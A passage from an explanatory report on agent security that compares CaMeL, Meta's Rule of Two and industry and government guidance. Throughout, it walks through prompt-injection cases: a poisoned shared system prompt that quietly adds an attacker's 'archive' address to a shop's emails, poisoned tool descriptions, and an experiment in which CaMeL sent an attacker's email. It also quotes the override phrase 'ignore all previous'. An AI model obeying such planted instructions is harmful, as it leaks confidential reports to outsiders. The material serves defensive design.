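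The shop's manager might approve twenty new addresses in a month because all of them belong to real customers and suppliers. If the twenty-first belongs to an attacker, the approval request looks the same as the others.

Tallam and Miller suggest dividing actions by risk. The agent could read a calendar without asking, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file, and require stronger approval before sending money or email outside the company. This would reduce the number of questions, but the manager's emails to suppliers would still need the stronger approval. A good list of approved contacts would probably help her more.

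### A poisoned prompt in the privileged model

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the privileged model receives only trustworthy text. Tallam and Miller object that an attacker could get hostile text into the user's first message, for instance through phishing. A poisoned shared prompt breaks the same assumption without involving the user.

Suppose the shop's developer copies instructions for planning office tasks from a public prompt library into the privileged model's system prompt. They include a line requiring a copy of every report to be sent to an "archive" address, which belongs to the instructions' publisher. The privileged model may then write a plan with two emails. The interpreter has no basis for flagging the extra email, because it is part of the plan.

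The result depends on how the shop wrote its policy:

- If the policy trusts any address that didn't come from an outside file, the publisher gets the report. His address came from the system prompt, so it has a trusted label.
- If the policy allows only recipients on the shop's own list, the interpreter stops the second email or asks the manager about it.

The list works because the publisher can't edit it. But it doesn't fix the plan, so the poisoned prompt could still make the agent send last year's report or skip a step.

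The job-applicant experiment supports this analysis. Once hostile text reached the notification agent's privileged model as an instruction, CaMeL sent the attacker's email. No policies were active in that test, so it doesn't show how often a good policy would have stopped the email.

Tool descriptions create a similar risk. Peters-Gill and colleagues count them among the trusted information that determines the plan, so a supplier who poisons an MCP tool's description can influence the privileged model. A poisoned manifest from a prompt library could do more harm by redirecting the privileged model's requests to the publisher's server, which could then write the entire plan.

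CaMeL would give better protection if the tampering affected only the quarantined model. An altered chat template could make that model return a false address or a misleading summary, but it couldn't add a tool call.

Tallam and Miller propose scanning the user's first message for suspicious links and phrases such as "ignore all previous". This scan would probably miss the archive instruction, which reads like an ordinary office rule. Tallam and Miller also call keyword filters brittle. The developer would do better to review the shared prompt, pin the reviewed version and store the recipient list where no prompt can change it.

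### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A company can get some of the same protection without building an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Microsoft recommends for workflows such as Cline's, allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: exposure to untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally.

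Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it also covers agents that change or delete things without sending data anywhere.

The manager's request involves all three properties, because the assistant reads notes that the supplier can edit, opens a private report and sends an email. The shop could follow the rule by letting the assistant read only notes written by its own staff. It could also limit emails to trusted recipients, which Meta treats as removing the third property.

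An agent may still have all three properties if a person approves its actions or the company has another reliable way to check them. It can also start a new session with an empty context, so text from the earlier session no longer affects it. Within a single session, it can search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

| | Rule of Two | CaMeL |
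|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | The combination of abilities in a session | Each tool call, according to the source of its values |
| What a company has to build | Limits on inputs, data or actions | An interpreter, data labels and a policy for each tool |
| The manager's request | Needs approval or a limit on recipients | Can run automatically if the policy allows the recipient |
| Main way it can fail | Someone overlooks an ability or approves without reading | A policy is too weak, or the privileged model receives hostile text |

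The Rule of Two is easier to explain and works with existing agents, so it makes sense as a starting point. CaMeL lets an agent do more with outside text, but it takes much more work to set up. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

A poisoned shared prompt can also defeat this rule. A system prompt from a stranger is untrusted input, even if the agent reads only the company's files. A developer who overlooks this might classify the agent as having private data and external communication but no untrusted input.

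### Who is responsible for an agent's permissions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on 3 June 2026. The document calls agent security a shared responsibility and says that guidance should match what each party controls. It praises CaMeL for offering deterministic guarantees and says the system "always knows exactly where each piece of data originated". That claim is too strong, given the gaps that Garby and colleagues found.

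A month earlier, on 1 May, CISA (2026) announced government guidance together with another US agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), divides its advice by stage of work and states who should follow each part.

| Party | Frontier Model Forum | Joint government guidance |
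|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anticipate how people will use their models, and defend against prompt injection | Give each agent its own identity and minimal permissions, and build in points where a person can stop it |
| Deployers or operators | Use sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring, and keep logs where appropriate | Increase access gradually, set limits the agent can't override, and monitor its actions |
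| Tool suppliers | Named as a separate group, but without specific duties in the list of responsibilities | Developers and vendors should verify suppliers' components and allow only approved tools and versions |
| Users | Decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant or revoke | The guidance addresses organisations, not individual users |

The Forum's brief gives tool suppliers the least to do, although a poisoned tool description starts with them. It gives users a difficult job. According to the brief, the possible damage grows with the permissions users grant, but people who click through approvals may create only "the illusion of oversight". The brief raises this as an open question and gives no measurements.

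The government guidance is stricter and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, since an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. CaMeL's check before every tool call fits that warning well. Even with CaMeL, though, automatically sending confidential reports to outsiders probably wouldn't count as a low-risk, non-sensitive task.

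The guidance tells developers and vendors to confirm that third-party components, such as tools and other agents, come from trusted sources. A shared prompt that guides the privileged model reasonably belongs in the same category. On that reading, the shop's developer should have checked the planning instructions before using them. The manager never saw them, so could hardly have checked them.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still directing organisations to the guidance. An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI also requires public agencies to assign responsibility for each AI agent and make people accountable for its decisions.

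OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. For example, the shop's assistant has a valid login for the manager's email account, but she never asked it to send a copy to the archive.
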